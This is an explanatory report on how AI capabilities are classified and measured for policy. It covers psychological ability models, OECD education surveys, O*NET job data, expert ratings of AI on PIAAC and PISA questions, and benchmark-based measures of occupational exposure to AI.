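# Taxonomies of AI Capabilities for Monitoring and Forecasting Progress

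## What a capability taxonomy is, and how human abilities are classified

A capability taxonomy divides what artificial intelligence (AI) systems can do into a small number of areas, such as language, problem solving or physical movement, with a rule for what belongs in each. Governments and researchers use these taxonomies to track AI progress in each area and to forecast its effects on work and education. Many taxonomies take their areas from research on people, mainly psychologists' tests of mental ability, large surveys of school and adult skills, and official descriptions of jobs.

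Computer scientists measure AI with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test items, and the scores now run into the thousands. *AI and the Future of Skills, Volume 1*, published in 2021 by the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body that compares its members' economies and schools, found that nobody had yet classified these tests systematically. A list based on work instead of tests is just as long. O*NET, the occupational database of the US Department of Labor, currently holds 18,838 statements of tasks that workers carry out. An education minister cannot follow either list. She could follow a taxonomy with a handful of areas (the OECD eventually settled on nine), provided that she can infer something about the underlying tasks from a change in one area.

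### Tasks, capabilities and indicators

A task is a specific piece of work. O*NET's *Secondary School Teachers, Except Special and Career/Technical Education* lists 32 tasks, including assigning and grading class work and homework. Grading even one essay draws on several abilities. The teacher has to read the essay, apply the marking scheme, notice where the argument goes wrong and write comments that a sixteen-year-old will understand. These correspond to four of the abilities that O*NET lists for teachers: written comprehension, deductive reasoning, problem sensitivity and written expression. O*NET links these abilities to the occupation as a whole, so matching them to essay grading is only an illustration.

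"Ability" here means a property of a person, and "capability" means a basic kind of thing that an AI system can do, such as understanding language. A benchmark for essay grading might consist of 500 essays that teachers have already marked, and a system's score would be the share of essays to which it gives the same mark as the teachers. An indicator is a published measure, updated over time, that summarises the evidence about one area for readers who do not follow the tests.

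Monitoring capabilities is efficient because a single capability, such as reading, is relevant to thousands of tasks, whereas a score on essay grading is relevant to only one. However, somebody who knows that a system reads and writes well still has to infer whether it can grade essays. With people, that inference is fairly safe, but OECD researchers observed in 2021 that most AI systems performed one narrow task and rarely combined their functions to do another. General-purpose language models have made that observation outdated for much work with text, but the researchers' advice to assess complete tasks alongside single capabilities still makes sense.

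### Cognitive psychology: abilities inferred from test scores

Psychologists get their list of abilities from correlations between test scores. In 1904 Charles Spearman noticed that people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others. Later research has found this pattern for practically any pair of tests, according to Kyllonen's *Taxonomy of cognitive abilities and measures for assessing artificial intelligence and robotics*, a chapter of the OECD's 2021 volume. But some pairs correlate much more strongly than others. Factor analysis, a statistical method, uses these differences to infer a few underlying abilities, or factors, from many test scores.

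As an invented example, suppose that a large group of people takes four tests, and their scores have the correlations below. A correlation of 1 means that two sets of scores rise together in a perfect linear relation, and 0 means that they have no linear relation.

| | Vocabulary | Reading | Paper folding | Block rotation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vocabulary | 1 | 0.72 | 0.36 | 0.27 |
| Reading | | 1 | 0.32 | 0.24 |
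| Paper folding | | | 1 | 0.48 |
| Block rotation | | | | 1 |

A single ability cannot produce the correlations in this table. If it could, each test would have a loading, a number for how closely its scores follow that ability, and the correlation between two tests would be the product of their loadings. Multiplying the vocabulary–reading correlation by the folding–rotation correlation would then give the same result as multiplying vocabulary–folding by reading–rotation, since both products contain the same four loadings. But the first product is 0.72 × 0.48 = 0.35 and the second is 0.36 × 0.24 = 0.09.

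A model with two abilities can reproduce the correlations in the table. Suppose vocabulary and reading have loadings of 0.9 and 0.8 on a verbal ability, paper folding and block rotation have loadings of 0.8 and 0.6 on a spatial ability, and the two abilities correlate at 0.5. Vocabulary and reading then correlate at 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72, vocabulary and paper folding correlate at 0.9 × 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.36, and the other four entries also match. Because abilities correlate with one another just as tests do, an analyst with eight or ten abilities can run the same procedure on them to look for something more general above them.

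In 1993 John Carroll published a reanalysis of 460 datasets from almost a century of testing and arranged the results in three layers. The Cattell-Horn-Carroll (CHC) model combines his work with that of Raymond Cattell and John Horn, who had arrived at a similar set of abilities. McGrew (2023), in *Carroll's Three-Stratum (3S) Cognitive Ability Theory at 30 Years*, recalls that the test author Richard Woodcock brokered the joint label in 1999, largely so that people working on two overlapping test batteries could talk to each other. Horn and Carroll continued to disagree about the top layer, the general factor *g*. Carroll thought it possibly reflected something biological that affects how efficiently a person processes information, though he admitted that it might be a mathematical artefact. Horn was sure that it was a statistical abstraction, not an ability.

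The model's current form has *g* at the top, 17 broad abilities below it, and more than 70 narrow ones at the bottom. Induction, for instance, is a narrow ability under fluid reasoning. *Cognitive–Mathematics Relations* (Niileksela, Hajovsky and colleagues, 2026) uses the eight broad cognitive abilities in the next table and notes that the model also includes reading and writing, and mathematics, as broad abilities.

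| Broad ability | What it covers | A typical test |
|---|---|---|
| Comprehension-knowledge | Knowledge and concepts acquired from education and culture | Vocabulary; filling in missing words |
| Fluid reasoning | Solving new problems without relying on learned methods | Finding the rule behind a grid of figures |
| Short-term working memory | Holding information in mind and manipulating it | Repeating digits backwards |
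| Long-term storage | Storing information in long-term memory | Learning pairs of words |
| Retrieval fluency | Getting at stored information fast and accurately | Listing words that begin with S and end with N |
| Visual processing | Using and transforming mental images | Folding paper in the mind |
| Auditory processing | Telling sounds apart, remembering and analysing them | Distinguishing speech sounds |
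| Processing speed | Doing simple mental work quickly and correctly | Easy synonym questions against the clock |

Kyllonen reports that the main models share roughly eight to ten broad abilities, but also that these divisions have drawn a good deal of criticism. One complaint is that the CHC model contains too many abilities with too little evidence for each. Another is that separate scores for separate areas often add less than their users believe, because *g* accounts for 30 to 70% of the differences between people on any one test. A rival model with three main branches (verbal, perceptual and image rotation) fits some of the data slightly better. Wendy Johnson, one of its architects, conceded that it had not found the natural divisions between abilities either, because "factor analysis spits back at us only what we put into it". Kyllonen still considers the broad abilities a sensible level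 at which to assess AI, but would add emotional intelligence and collaboration and treat processing speed as less central.

### Education: levels described in words

A score on a CHC test mainly places a person relative to other people. Education surveys describe what somebody with a given score can do, which is more useful to a policy maker. The OECD runs the two best-known surveys. Its Programme for International Student Assessment (PISA) tests 15-year-olds. More than 760,000 students in 91 countries and economies took part in the 2025 round, which, according to the OECD, focused on science and also covered reading, mathematics and learning in the digital world. The OECD's Programme for the International Assessment of Adult Competencies (PIAAC) tests people aged 16 to 65 about once every ten years, most recently in 2022–23 in 31 countries and economies. The OECD's *How many adults have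 low skills, and why does it matter?* explains that this latest round measured literacy, numeracy and adaptive problem solving (reaching a goal in a changing situation where no method is immediately available).

Expert groups chose these subjects, drawing on research and their own judgement. In the OECD's 2021 volume, Greiff and Dörendahl separate the core subjects from "transversal" skills, which apply across many situations. PISA tested creative problem solving in 2012 and collaborative problem solving in 2015, when students worked with computer agents through a chat window. An education taxonomy therefore contains what experts and governments consider worth teaching, whether or not the skills are statistically distinct.

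Both surveys rest on item response theory, a family of models that give the probability of a correct answer from the test-taker's ability and the item's difficulty. The basic formula is

P = 1 / (1 + exp(−a(ability − difficulty)))

where a describes how sharply the chance of success rises with ability. Take a = 1.5, a person of ability 2 and an item of difficulty 1. The exponent is −1.5, and P = 1 / (1 + 0.22) = 0.82. On an item of difficulty 3 the same person's chance falls to 0.18, and where ability equals difficulty it is exactly one half. People and test items thus share one scale, which allows the survey's designers to look at the items around a given score and describe in words what they require. The literacy levels below condense the descriptions in the OECD's *Literacy, numeracy and adaptive problem solving among adults in 2023*, with the average share of adults at each level in the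 participating OECD countries.

| Level | Score | Adults | What adults at this level can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 1 | Under 176 | 8.9% | Tell whether a sentence makes sense |
| 1 | 176 to under 226 | 17.1% | Find clearly signalled information on a single page |
| 2 | 226 to under 276 | 31.4% | Find information in longer texts with some distractions, and draw simple inferences |
| 3 | 276 to under 326 | 30.9% | Compare and evaluate information across several pages or conflicting sources |
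| 4 | 326 to under 376 | 10.6% | Work through long, dense texts on abstract and unfamiliar matters |
| 5 | 376 and over | 1.1% | Presumably, combine several dense texts and judge unfamiliar sources |

The word "presumably" is the OECD's. Testing time was too short for the hardest tasks, so the survey contains no direct evidence about Level 5, and the OECD extrapolated from the most difficult Level 4 items. A scale can describe its top level as fully as the others even if nobody has tested it. The survey's scores also allow the middle bands to be equally wide, at 50 points each. When a scale has only descriptions, a higher level is harder than a lower one, but nobody can tell by how much.

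Describing levels in words also helps outsiders understand what a threshold means. PISA's science scale runs from Level 1b up to Level 6, and the OECD's *Student performance in PISA 2025* treats Level 2 as the baseline for taking part in society, because students at that level move from knowing some science to using it. For example, they can give a simple explanation of an everyday phenomenon or judge a source by one basic criterion, such as expertise. On average across OECD countries, 26% of students score below Level 2.

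### Occupational analysis: what jobs require

Occupational analysts start from jobs, which include activities that neither school subjects nor mental tests cover. The list in O*NET's *Browse by Abilities* is therefore much more physical. It has 52 abilities: 21 cognitive, 9 physical (stamina, trunk strength), 10 psychomotor (finger dexterity, reaction time) and 12 sensory (night vision, sound localisation). More than half concern the body and the senses, which matters for monitoring robots as well as chatbots. The cognitive part largely agrees with the CHC model, as Kyllonen points out, but the list has no entry for emotional intelligence or collaboration. O*NET lists related items, such as social perceptiveness and negotiation, under skills.

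The ratings attached to the list make it valuable for forecasting. O*NET's *Abilities* file rates the importance and level of each of the 52 abilities in 910 occupations, which makes 94,640 ratings in all. Speaking, for example, is important to both a receptionist and a trial lawyer, but the lawyer needs a higher level of it. If researchers could place AI on the same level scale, they could calculate a capability gap, the difference between the level of an ability that a job requires and the level AI has reached.

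### Carrying human categories over to machines

Such a subtraction assumes that a test measures the same thing in a machine as in a person. Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures the ability its makers say it measures, and Kyllonen describes several ways in which tests fall short of it. A pupil with poor eyesight may fail a mathematics question because they can't see its diagram clearly, and an AI model that calculates well may fail it because it misreads the diagram. Coaching can raise a pupil's score without raising the ability, as can training an AI model on data that contain the test questions. In both cases, the sign is a score out of line with scores on related tests.

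A test may also cover too little of the ability it is meant to measure. Vocabulary is only part of verbal ability, but a vocabulary test is a useful indicator of a person's overall verbal ability because people who know many words usually read well too. This relationship need not hold for software. A simple program with a dictionary would get full marks on the vocabulary test but could not follow a paragraph.

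Factor analysis has a related blind spot, probably the most serious one for this purpose. It identifies abilities from differences between people, so it misses those that everyone has. If every healthy adult can cross a cluttered room, they all get the same score, which can't correlate with anything, and no factor appears. The OECD researchers warned in 2021 that taxonomies of human skills leave out many basic skills for this reason, and that AI systems do not necessarily have them. Their examples were finding one's way through a complex physical environment, understanding basic language and knowing the basic rules of the world. Language has since become a strength of AI, but the general point still holds. The researchers suggested looking for suitable tests in research on animals, small children and patients with brain damage.

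The resulting unevenness is called jaggedness: AI is strong in some areas and weak in others that people find no harder. Among people, *g* links abilities across areas, so one overall score carries much of the information. An average is less informative for AI, because a system that averages 60 might have scored 60 in each of language, reasoning and movement, or 100, 70 and 10 respectively. Distinguishing these cases requires a capability profile, which reports each area separately.

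## Giving AI the tests designed for people

The simplest way to build a capability profile is to take a test that thousands of people have already taken and find out which questions AI can answer. The test comes with areas, difficulty levels and a human baseline, meaning the scores of a stated group of people on the same questions. OECD researchers tried this with both of the organisation's surveys. They first asked experts what AI could do, and later gave the questions to language models.

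### What computer scientists expected

In May 2016 Stuart Elliott of the OECD brought 11 computer scientists together for two days to rate AI on PIAAC's questions in literacy, numeracy and problem solving with computers. They answered yes, no or maybe to whether AI could answer each question. Nobody had built a system for PIAAC, so the experts had to imagine a research team adapting existing techniques to the test with one year and one million dollars. Elliott published the ratings in 2017 in *Computers and the Future of Skill Demand*, in the chapter *Assessment of computer capabilities to answer questions*. He concluded that computers were close to the proficiency of most adults in the workforce, and that only 13% of workers used these skills every day at a level clearly above computers.

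The OECD's *Is Education Losing the Race with Technology?* (2023) describes the follow-up. In December 2021, 11 experts, six of them from the first group, rated 57 literacy and 56 numeracy questions in an online survey. This time they used a scale from 0% (certain that AI cannot do it) to 100% (certain that it can). The researchers loosely followed the Delphi method, in which experts rate separately, see the group's ratings, discuss the differences and may change their minds. None of the experts changed their minds after a four-hour discussion.

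To score AI, the researchers counted a question as solvable if most of the experts with a definite opinion thought AI could answer it. They applied the same rule to the 2016 ratings, which Elliott had averaged, so the 2016 figures below differ from his. The numeracy column also reflects ratings from four experts who joined in 2022.

| Difficulty of the questions | Literacy, AI 2016 | Literacy, AI 2021 | Literacy, average adult | Numeracy, AI 2021–22 |
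|---|---|---|---|---|
| Level 1 and below | 100% | 100% | 90% | 67% |
| Level 2 | 71% | 93% | 68% | 75% |
| Level 3 | 48% | 68% | 43% | 63% |
| Level 4 and above | 20% | 70% | 20% | 40% |
| All questions | 55% | 80% | 50% | 66% |

The rise in AI's literacy score is consistent with the introduction of large pre-trained language models in 2018. A score of 80% falls between the scores of typical adults at Level 3 (67%) and Level 4 (86%). Only about 10% of adults in the participating OECD countries perform above Level 3.

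The adult and AI columns measure slightly different things. The adult figure is a chance of success, whereas the AI figure is the share of questions that most experts thought AI could answer. If six out of ten experts had said yes to every question, AI would have scored 100%, even though the other four thought it would fail them all. This matters little in literacy, where the average majority was 78%. In numeracy, the average majority was 62%, and a single vote often decided whether a question counted as solvable.

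The numeracy score was also 14 percentage points lower than in 2016. The OECD researchers call this decline implausible and trace much of it to the kind of system the experts had in mind. One question shows a salesperson's mileage log and asks for the travel expenses due for her last trip. Some experts reasoned that a team with enough similar tables could train a system to do this. Others wanted one system that could answer every numeracy question, including similar ones outside the test, and doubted that anyone could build it. Five experts gave AI average ratings between 0 and 20%, and four gave it between 80 and 100%. Vasile Rus's rating fell from 70% to 2% because he now assumed a more general system, while Kenneth Forbus's rose from 51% to 98%. Among the six experts who rated AI in both years, the numeracy score rose at every level of difficulty, so the direction of the change depended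 on which experts were counted.

In September 2022 the researchers asked four specialists in AI mathematical reasoning for ratings, giving them clearer instructions and nine sample questions. Their ratings still differed, but in discussion all four agreed that AI could not yet do the numeracy test but soon would be able to. Three had allowed for progress during the imagined year of development, and the fourth had rated the techniques as they were.

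The experts agreed much more about AI's future performance. In 2016 three of them forecast that by 2026 AI would answer 80% of the hardest literacy questions and 40% of the hardest numeracy questions. In the follow-up, the majority forecast for 2026 was 100% on both tests.

### GPT against 15-year-olds

The OECD tried a larger panel in 2022, using 20 science questions from PISA. *AI and the Future of Skills, Volume 2* (2023) reports that the researchers first asked 12 of their earlier experts and then invited more than 180 new ones, of whom 33 took part. Average confidence that AI could solve the easy questions was 78% in the first group and 73% in the second. For the hard questions, it fell to 56% and 45%. It is reassuring that the two groups broadly agreed, but average confidence has no human equivalent, because a student gets each question either right or wrong.

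Chatbots soon made it possible to skip the experts, because one general system could attempt every question. The OECD gave PISA questions to two OpenAI models: GPT-3.5, released in November 2022, and GPT-4, released in March 2023. According to the OECD's *Artificial intelligence and education and skills*, GPT-3.5 solved 73% of the reading questions and 66% of the science questions, and GPT-4 solved 85% and 84%. Both models did better than the average student in these two subjects. In mathematics, the OECD's *Putting AI to the test* gives 35% for GPT-3.5 and 40% for GPT-4, against 51% for students. Schleicher's *ChatGPT and PISA*, a post on an OECD blog, gives 28% and 46% for the two models. The two accounts differ on how fast the models were improving, but both put GPT-4 below the students.

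These results are out of date, because current models solve mathematics far harder than any in a school survey and routinely read long documents and charts. They would probably answer nearly all of the PISA and PIAAC questions correctly, much as the experts forecast for 2026, although this is inferred from their performance on harder tasks rather than measured on either test. The most likely exceptions are questions that depend on the details of a picture. If so, neither test would be much use for monitoring the best models, because their scores would have little room to improve.

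### Why a pass means less in a machine

A harder test would keep AI systems from scoring at or near the maximum, but it would still be unclear what their scores on a test designed for people mean.

PIAAC's 57 literacy questions are a sample, like those of any test, and they matter because an adult who can answer them can probably also understand a lease or the leaflet in a box of pills. Greiff and Dörendahl therefore advise judging AI on the underlying trait rather than on specific questions, which requires many questions set in different contexts. But inferring the trait from the answers assumes that abilities go together as they do in people. They may not in software, where a program can have a dictionary but be unable to follow a paragraph.

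The OECD's own results give some reason to doubt that AI can be placed on the human scale. In the item response formula, the chance of a correct answer always falls as difficulty rises, whatever the person's ability. In the experts' numeracy ratings, however, AI scored 67% on the easiest questions and 75% on the next level up. That reversal is weak evidence by itself, because the easiest group had only nine questions and one more "yes" rating would have removed it. The comparison with adults is stronger evidence. A Level 2 adult gets 89% of the easiest questions right, well above AI, yet AI matched Level 3 adults on the hardest questions, so no single position on the scale fits both results.

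GPT-4's PISA results support the same conclusion without relying on anyone's opinion. The model comfortably beat the average student in reading and science but fell short in mathematics. Some students have this profile, but people's abilities are correlated, so a teacher who knew only the reading score would have guessed wrong about the mathematics score.

AI can also fail a test question without lacking the skill the question is meant to test. One PIAAC question asks how many bottles there are in a photograph of packaged bottles. Most adults find it easy, and the arithmetic is easy for a machine too, but the experts gave it their lowest rating because the packaging makes many of the bottles hard for a machine to recognise. The researchers tried to separate the tested skill from such extra demands by asking experts which parts of a task AI could do. Few experts answered this, and the OECD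 dropped it from later surveys.

A pass can be just as misleading. One of the optimists in the numeracy group proposed training a separate system for each type of question, plus a classifier to send each question to the right system. The experts thought this might work but that small changes to the tasks would defeat it. A team could therefore have passed the numeracy test with a machine that had no general ability with numbers. Today's language models are much broader, so this particular worry has faded.

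Contamination, the presence of test questions in a model's training data, remains a problem. The OECD had already published the 20 science questions used in the 2022 study, and developers train language models on huge amounts of public text. Suppose a model has memorised the answers to half of a test and can really solve 60% of such questions. Its score will be 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 80%. If a later version can solve 90%, the score becomes 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.9 = 95%. Someone using the test to monitor progress would overestimate both versions and see a 30-point improvement as only 15 points. New or unpublished questions would help, but the OECD would have to write them and try them out on people, which takes away much of the convenience of borrowing a test.

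### Would job tests be better?

In *Abilities and skills*, a chapter of the OECD's 2021 volume, the psychologist Phillip Ackerman argues that ability tests don't measure specific skills, even in people. Psychologists designed them to predict which people will do well in school or training. An employer can't tell from a good score on Raven's Progressive Matrices, a test of reasoning with abstract figures, whether someone can do carpentry or physics. But people can learn these things, and the test helps to predict how well. Ackerman doubts that such potential means much for a machine. In his example, a robot arm with six joints could in principle do an enormous range of jobs, but its software limits it to a few.

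He would rather use the exams people take to get licensed for a job, especially those that combine factual questions with a practical demonstration. Candidates for a barber's licence in New York, for example, have to comb, taper and finish an actual haircut. He plans to survey OECD countries for such exams, have specialists sort the jobs or tasks by the abilities they require, and then draw a sample from each group.

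Ackerman's criticism applies most strongly to intelligence tests. PISA and PIAAC are closer to what he wants, because people taking them read and calculate with realistic materials. Licensing examinations also have weaknesses, some of which Ackerman points out. Most establish only that a candidate is good enough, so they cannot separate a competent practitioner from an excellent one. A barber's examiner also has no reason to check skills that nearly every adult has, such as understanding a customer's request or picking up a dropped comb. Ackerman notes that jobs that need little training, such as clearing restaurant tables, may be especially hard for AI and robots because they rely on such skills. A licensing test would show more directly than an intelligence test whether a system can do the tested task, but a pass would not show whether it can do the rest of the job.

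### The case for education tests

The OECD researchers knew about most of these problems and still saw good reasons to use education tests. Each question describes a task precisely, so different experts can rate the same task and repeat the exercise years later. The questions run from easy to hard. Teachers and officials also already know what the tests are about, which is rarely true of computer scientists' benchmarks. The computer scientists Peter Clark and Oren Etzioni had made a similar case in 2016, calling standardised tests "accessible, easily comprehensible, clearly measurable".

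The other advantage of these tests is their data on people. Because PIAAC also collects data on people's work, the OECD could estimate that 59% of the workforce used literacy every day and were no more proficient at it than AI was in 2021. An ordinary AI benchmark can't produce such an estimate. Comparisons with people need some care, though, because people's scores change too. The OECD's *PISA 2025* (2026) reports the lowest average scores in reading and mathematics since the survey began, with reading down 28 points in ten years, or about a year and a half of learning. An AI system whose reading performance was the same in 2015 and 2025 would therefore have improved relative to the average student.

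These are good reasons to publish AI's results on human tests, but they don't justify inferring that an AI can do everything else a person with the same score can do. If anything, the tests' familiarity makes that mistake easier. An education minister who reads that AI has reached Level 3 in literacy will naturally picture a Level 3 adult, who can also hold a conversation and notice when a form has a page missing. To find out how much of that picture is right, researchers would have to give the same models both the test and a range of the everyday tasks it stands for, and see whether the test scores predict success on those tasks. The OECD still aims for a standard test, but not necessarily one designed for people. Its *From PISA to AI* describes the long-term goal as "a PISA for AI", a systematic set of relevant and valid assessments of AI.

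## How the OECD's experts chose what to monitor

PISA and PIAAC cover only a few subjects, such as reading, mathematics and science. To monitor AI more broadly, the OECD had to decide which other areas to include, and in October 2020 it put the question to psychologists and computer scientists at an online workshop. Their papers make up most of the OECD's 2021 volume. In the closing chapter, *Building an assessment of artificial intelligence capabilities*, Elliott recalls that his team had hoped to end up with one comprehensive taxonomy and a set of tests to go with it. This seemed realistic because psychologists had produced so many taxonomies. The experts' papers persuaded him that the project should combine several approaches instead.

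### Where the experts disagreed

The experts disagreed about whether to start from human abilities or from the known weaknesses of AI. The psychologists offered categories and tests that their field had refined over a century. The computer scientists acknowledged that AI researchers often borrow from this work, but warned that human tests can be misleading and incomplete when given to machines. Ernest Davis and Richard Granger described "brittle" systems, whose results change drastically after a tiny change in the task. Davis's chapter shows how changes to a photograph that people can't see may lead a system to confuse a pig with an airliner, a weakness that human eye tests don't check for.

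Kenneth Forbus used both starting points. He described three revolutions in AI, in learning, knowledge and reasoning, which correspond roughly to three of Carroll's broad human abilities. He also listed abilities that AI lacked and that tests for adults seldom cover: learning from a single example, knowledge of one's own past experience, and common sense. A fourth revolution, still to come, would produce systems that combined all this to carry out real tasks in context. Elliott thought such a list could become an early warning system, because policy makers could be told which abilities were missing and then watch for them to appear.

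The experts also disagreed about whether to test capabilities one at a time or to test whole tasks. Psychologists in Kyllonen's tradition design tests that isolate a single ability as far as possible. Ackerman preferred job tests, as did Britta Rüschoff, who described the practical examinations in German vocational training. Hernández-Orallo, in *Identifying artificial intelligence capabilities*, argued against relying on tasks, because success at one task is weak evidence of success at another. Computers beat the best human chess players in the late 1990s but needed another 20 years to do the same at Go, and the winning programs used completely different methods.

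Guillaume Avrin, who evaluates AI at France's national testing laboratory, gave the best reason for testing both separate abilities and complete tasks. A system that grades essays badly may be unable to follow an argument, which separate tests of reading and reasoning would reveal. Or it may follow the argument and understand the marking scheme but fail to apply the scheme to the essay, which only the complete task would reveal.

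Elliott's solution was to draw on three kinds of source: human ability frameworks, lists of capabilities missing from AI, and real-world tasks. For language, he combined four tests:

- a vocabulary test, as used in psychology;
- the Winograd Schema Challenge, which computer scientists designed to test common sense through pronouns (in "the trophy doesn't fit in the suitcase because it is too big", what is too big?);
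- a PISA reading task with a written answer;
- an examination for manufacturing technicians, who spend several hours building a device from technical drawings and discuss the work with examiners.

This covers much more than any one test would. But Elliott concedes, using a distinction from the psychologist Art Graesser, that it mostly adds complementary approaches together. It has no rule for what to conclude if a system passes three of the tests and fails the fourth. It also leaves open how many areas there should be, though two of the experts had detailed proposals on this.

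### Kyllonen's list

Kyllonen wanted a taxonomy that was comprehensive but short, with little overlap between abilities and a clear scientific reason for including each one. He went through nine groups of human abilities, starting from the broad abilities of the CHC model and related models, and added two more. The last column of the table summarizes his comments on how useful each would be for assessing AI.

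| Ability | Example of a test | Use for assessing AI |
|---|---|---|
| Fluid intelligence | Finding the rule in a pattern; drawing conclusions from premises | Central |
| Crystallised intelligence | Vocabulary; reading comprehension | Central |
| Visual perception | Imagining a red block cut into 27 cubes and counting those with one red side | Central |
| Retrieval and creativity | Listing what would happen if people didn't have to eat | Central |
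| Memory | Recalling a list of words or digits | Perhaps unnecessary |
| Auditory perception | Telling speech sounds apart | Less relevant |
| Psychomotor ability | Following a moving target by hand | Less central |
| Processing speed | Very easy questions against the clock | Little to learn |
| Smell, touch and sense of movement | (none given) | Less central |
| Emotional intelligence (added) | Saying how a man feels when he can't get his new phone to work | Worth adding |
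| Collaboration and communication (added) | Reaching a group decision when each member knows different facts | Worth adding |

Six areas remain after the doubtful entries are removed. Kyllonen had good evidence for emotional intelligence, because researchers who gave people both emotional and conventional tests had found a separate broad factor. He was less sure about collaboration, because he did not know whether anyone could test it fairly in a machine.

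Two of Kyllonen's exclusions are questionable. He notes that psychomotor abilities are important in many jobs, so a project about the future of work should not ignore them. He would leave out memory partly because technology has reduced the need to memorise arbitrary strings of words and symbols, and partly because working memory overlaps with fluid intelligence in people. Neither reason addresses Forbus's point that AI systems lacked knowledge of their own past experience. An assistant that forgets every conversation is seriously limited, however well it reasons.

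### Fourteen abilities that can come apart

Hernández-Orallo objected that such lists are made with factor analysis, which merges two abilities if they always occur together in people, even when they work quite differently and a machine could easily have only one. He therefore proposed 14 abilities that he and Karina Vold had published in 2019. They had combined lists from human psychology, research on animal cognition and several branches of AI. They kept two abilities separate if some system, natural or artificial, could conceivably master one while failing at the other.

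The table lists all 14, grouped into people, ideas and things. The grouping comes from *Measuring the occupational impact of AI* (Tolan, Pesole and colleagues, 2021), which used the list to study jobs.

| Group | Ability | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| People | Communication | Getting the right message to others through suitable channels |
| People | Emotion and self-control | Understanding emotions and controlling one's own |
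| People | Mind modelling and social interaction | Working out what others believe, want and intend |
| People | Metacognition and confidence assessment | Judging one's own abilities and chances of success |
| Ideas | Memory processes | Storing information and recovering it later |
| Ideas | Attention and search | Picking out what is relevant |
| Ideas | Planning, sequential decision-making and acting | Anticipating consequences and choosing a course of action |
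| Ideas | Comprehension and expression | Understanding and producing language and other representations of ideas |
| Ideas | Conceptualisation, learning and abstraction | Generalising from examples and building up knowledge |
| Ideas | Quantitative and logical reasoning | Drawing new conclusions from numbers, facts or rules |
| Things | Sensorimotor interaction | Perceiving and manipulating objects |
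| Things | Navigation | Moving oneself or objects safely between places |
| Things | Visual processing | Recognising objects and symbols in images and video |
| Things | Auditory processing | Recognising speech, music and other sounds |

Under this criterion, visual processing and sensorimotor interaction are separate abilities because each can exist without the other. A program that labels photographs can recognise a cup but can't pick one up, while a blind person can pick up a cup but can't recognise it in a photograph. Navigation gets its own entry for the same reason, although a factor analysis of healthy adults' scores would probably not identify it as a separate ability.

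But the criterion doesn't limit how finely abilities can be divided. A pocket calculator multiplies perfectly but can't tell whether a conclusion follows from two premises, and a program for checking logical arguments might be unable to multiply. By the same reasoning, quantitative and logical reasoning should be two abilities. Memory could be split as well, because a language model without an added memory can recall many facts from its training but nothing from yesterday's conversation. Hernández-Orallo says that he and Vold also wanted a manageable number of areas. The 14 they chose are therefore a compromise, and a system can still be strong in one part of an area and weak in another.

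### Linking AI research to jobs

Tolan and colleagues used the 14 abilities to connect 59 work tasks, taken from PIAAC, O*NET and a European survey of working conditions, to 328 AI benchmarks. The two lists are hard to match directly. Several of the researchers had already joined them in *Does AI Qualify for the Job?* (Martínez-Plumed, Tolan and colleagues, 2020), and the team now used them to rank 119 occupations.

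Six annotators decided which abilities each task inherently requires, regardless of whether a person or a robot does it. They worked in two rounds, with a discussion in between, and an ability counted if at least two of them had chosen it. All six agreed that writing letters requires comprehension and communication. Attention and search counted as required for carrying heavy loads, although only two annotators had chosen it. AI specialists then linked the benchmarks to the abilities in a similar way.

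In a simple example of the calculation, an office clerk and a furniture mover have jobs made up of three tasks: writing letters, calculating prices and carrying heavy loads. On a scale from 0 to 1, the clerk does these tasks with intensities of 0.8, 0.6 and 0.1, and the mover with intensities of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.7. These numbers are invented, but the links between tasks and abilities come from the annotators.

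Writing letters gives the clerk 0.8 each for comprehension and communication. Calculating prices adds 0.6 for quantitative reasoning, and carrying loads adds 0.1 each for sensorimotor interaction, navigation and attention. Dividing each number by the total, 2.5, gives weights that add up to 1. The mover's weights are calculated the same way.

For the AI side, suppose an archive holds 40 documents about a reading benchmark, 20 about a math word-problem benchmark and 10 about a robot benchmark. The reading benchmark requires comprehension, the word problems require comprehension and quantitative reasoning, and the robot benchmark requires sensorimotor interaction and navigation. Each document adds one point to every ability its benchmark requires, so comprehension gets 60 points, quantitative reasoning 20, and the two robot abilities 10 each. Dividing each score by the total of 100 gives that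 ability's share of research.

| Ability | Clerk's weight | Mover's weight | Share of AI research |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comprehension and expression | 0.32 | 0.04 | 0.6 |
| Communication | 0.32 | 0.04 | 0 |
| Quantitative and logical reasoning | 0.24 | 0.08 | 0.2 |
| Sensorimotor interaction | 0.04 | 0.28 | 0.1 |
| Navigation | 0.04 | 0.28 | 0.1 |
| Attention and search | 0.04 | 0.28 | 0 |

Multiplying each weight by the research share and adding the results gives an exposure score of 0.25 for the clerk and 0.10 for the mover. The full method also averages similar tasks so that a type of work doesn't count for more just because the surveys ask more questions about it.

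The weights for each occupation add up to 1 so that progress in one ability counts for less when the occupation also depends on others. Surgeons and people who screen offensive images both depend heavily on vision, but surgeons also need skilled hands, so their weight for vision is lower and research on vision alone raises their score less.

Using research data from 2018, Tolan and colleagues found that electrical and electronics engineers, database professionals and software developers were the most exposed. Office clerks ranked above about 80% of the occupations and doctors above about 70%, while lorry drivers, builders and cooks were all in the bottom quarter. Better-paid occupations tended to be more exposed. Most of the exposure came from abilities that deal with ideas, and there was almost no research on mind modelling or metacognition. The researchers stressed that exposure might mean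 AI helps people in these jobs rather than replacing them.

The broad pattern has held up fairly well, since language models have so far affected programming and office work more than cooking or building. The rankings of individual occupations were much less certain. Hotel and restaurant managers rose from the 12th percentile to the 62nd when the researchers raised the annotations by one standard deviation to allow for uncertainty. The scores also correlated only weakly to moderately, below 0.5, with three earlier measures of occupational exposure.

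### Why research activity is a poor sign of progress

The reason for counting documents instead of using benchmark scores is that the counts are all in the same unit, while the scores have no common scale. As Hernández-Orallo points out, a score of 90% on an image recognition test can't be averaged with 570 points in Pac-Man. Different systems had also set the records on different benchmarks, so an average of the records would not have described any actual system.

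But document counts measure research effort, which may not produce progress. Suppose that the robot benchmark in the example becomes fashionable and the number of documents about it rises from 10 to 60, without any robot improving. The research shares become 0.3 for comprehension, 0.1 for quantitative reasoning and 0.3 for each of the robot abilities. The mover's exposure nearly doubles to 0.19, and the clerk's falls to 0.14. The mover now has the higher exposure, although AI's abilities have not changed.

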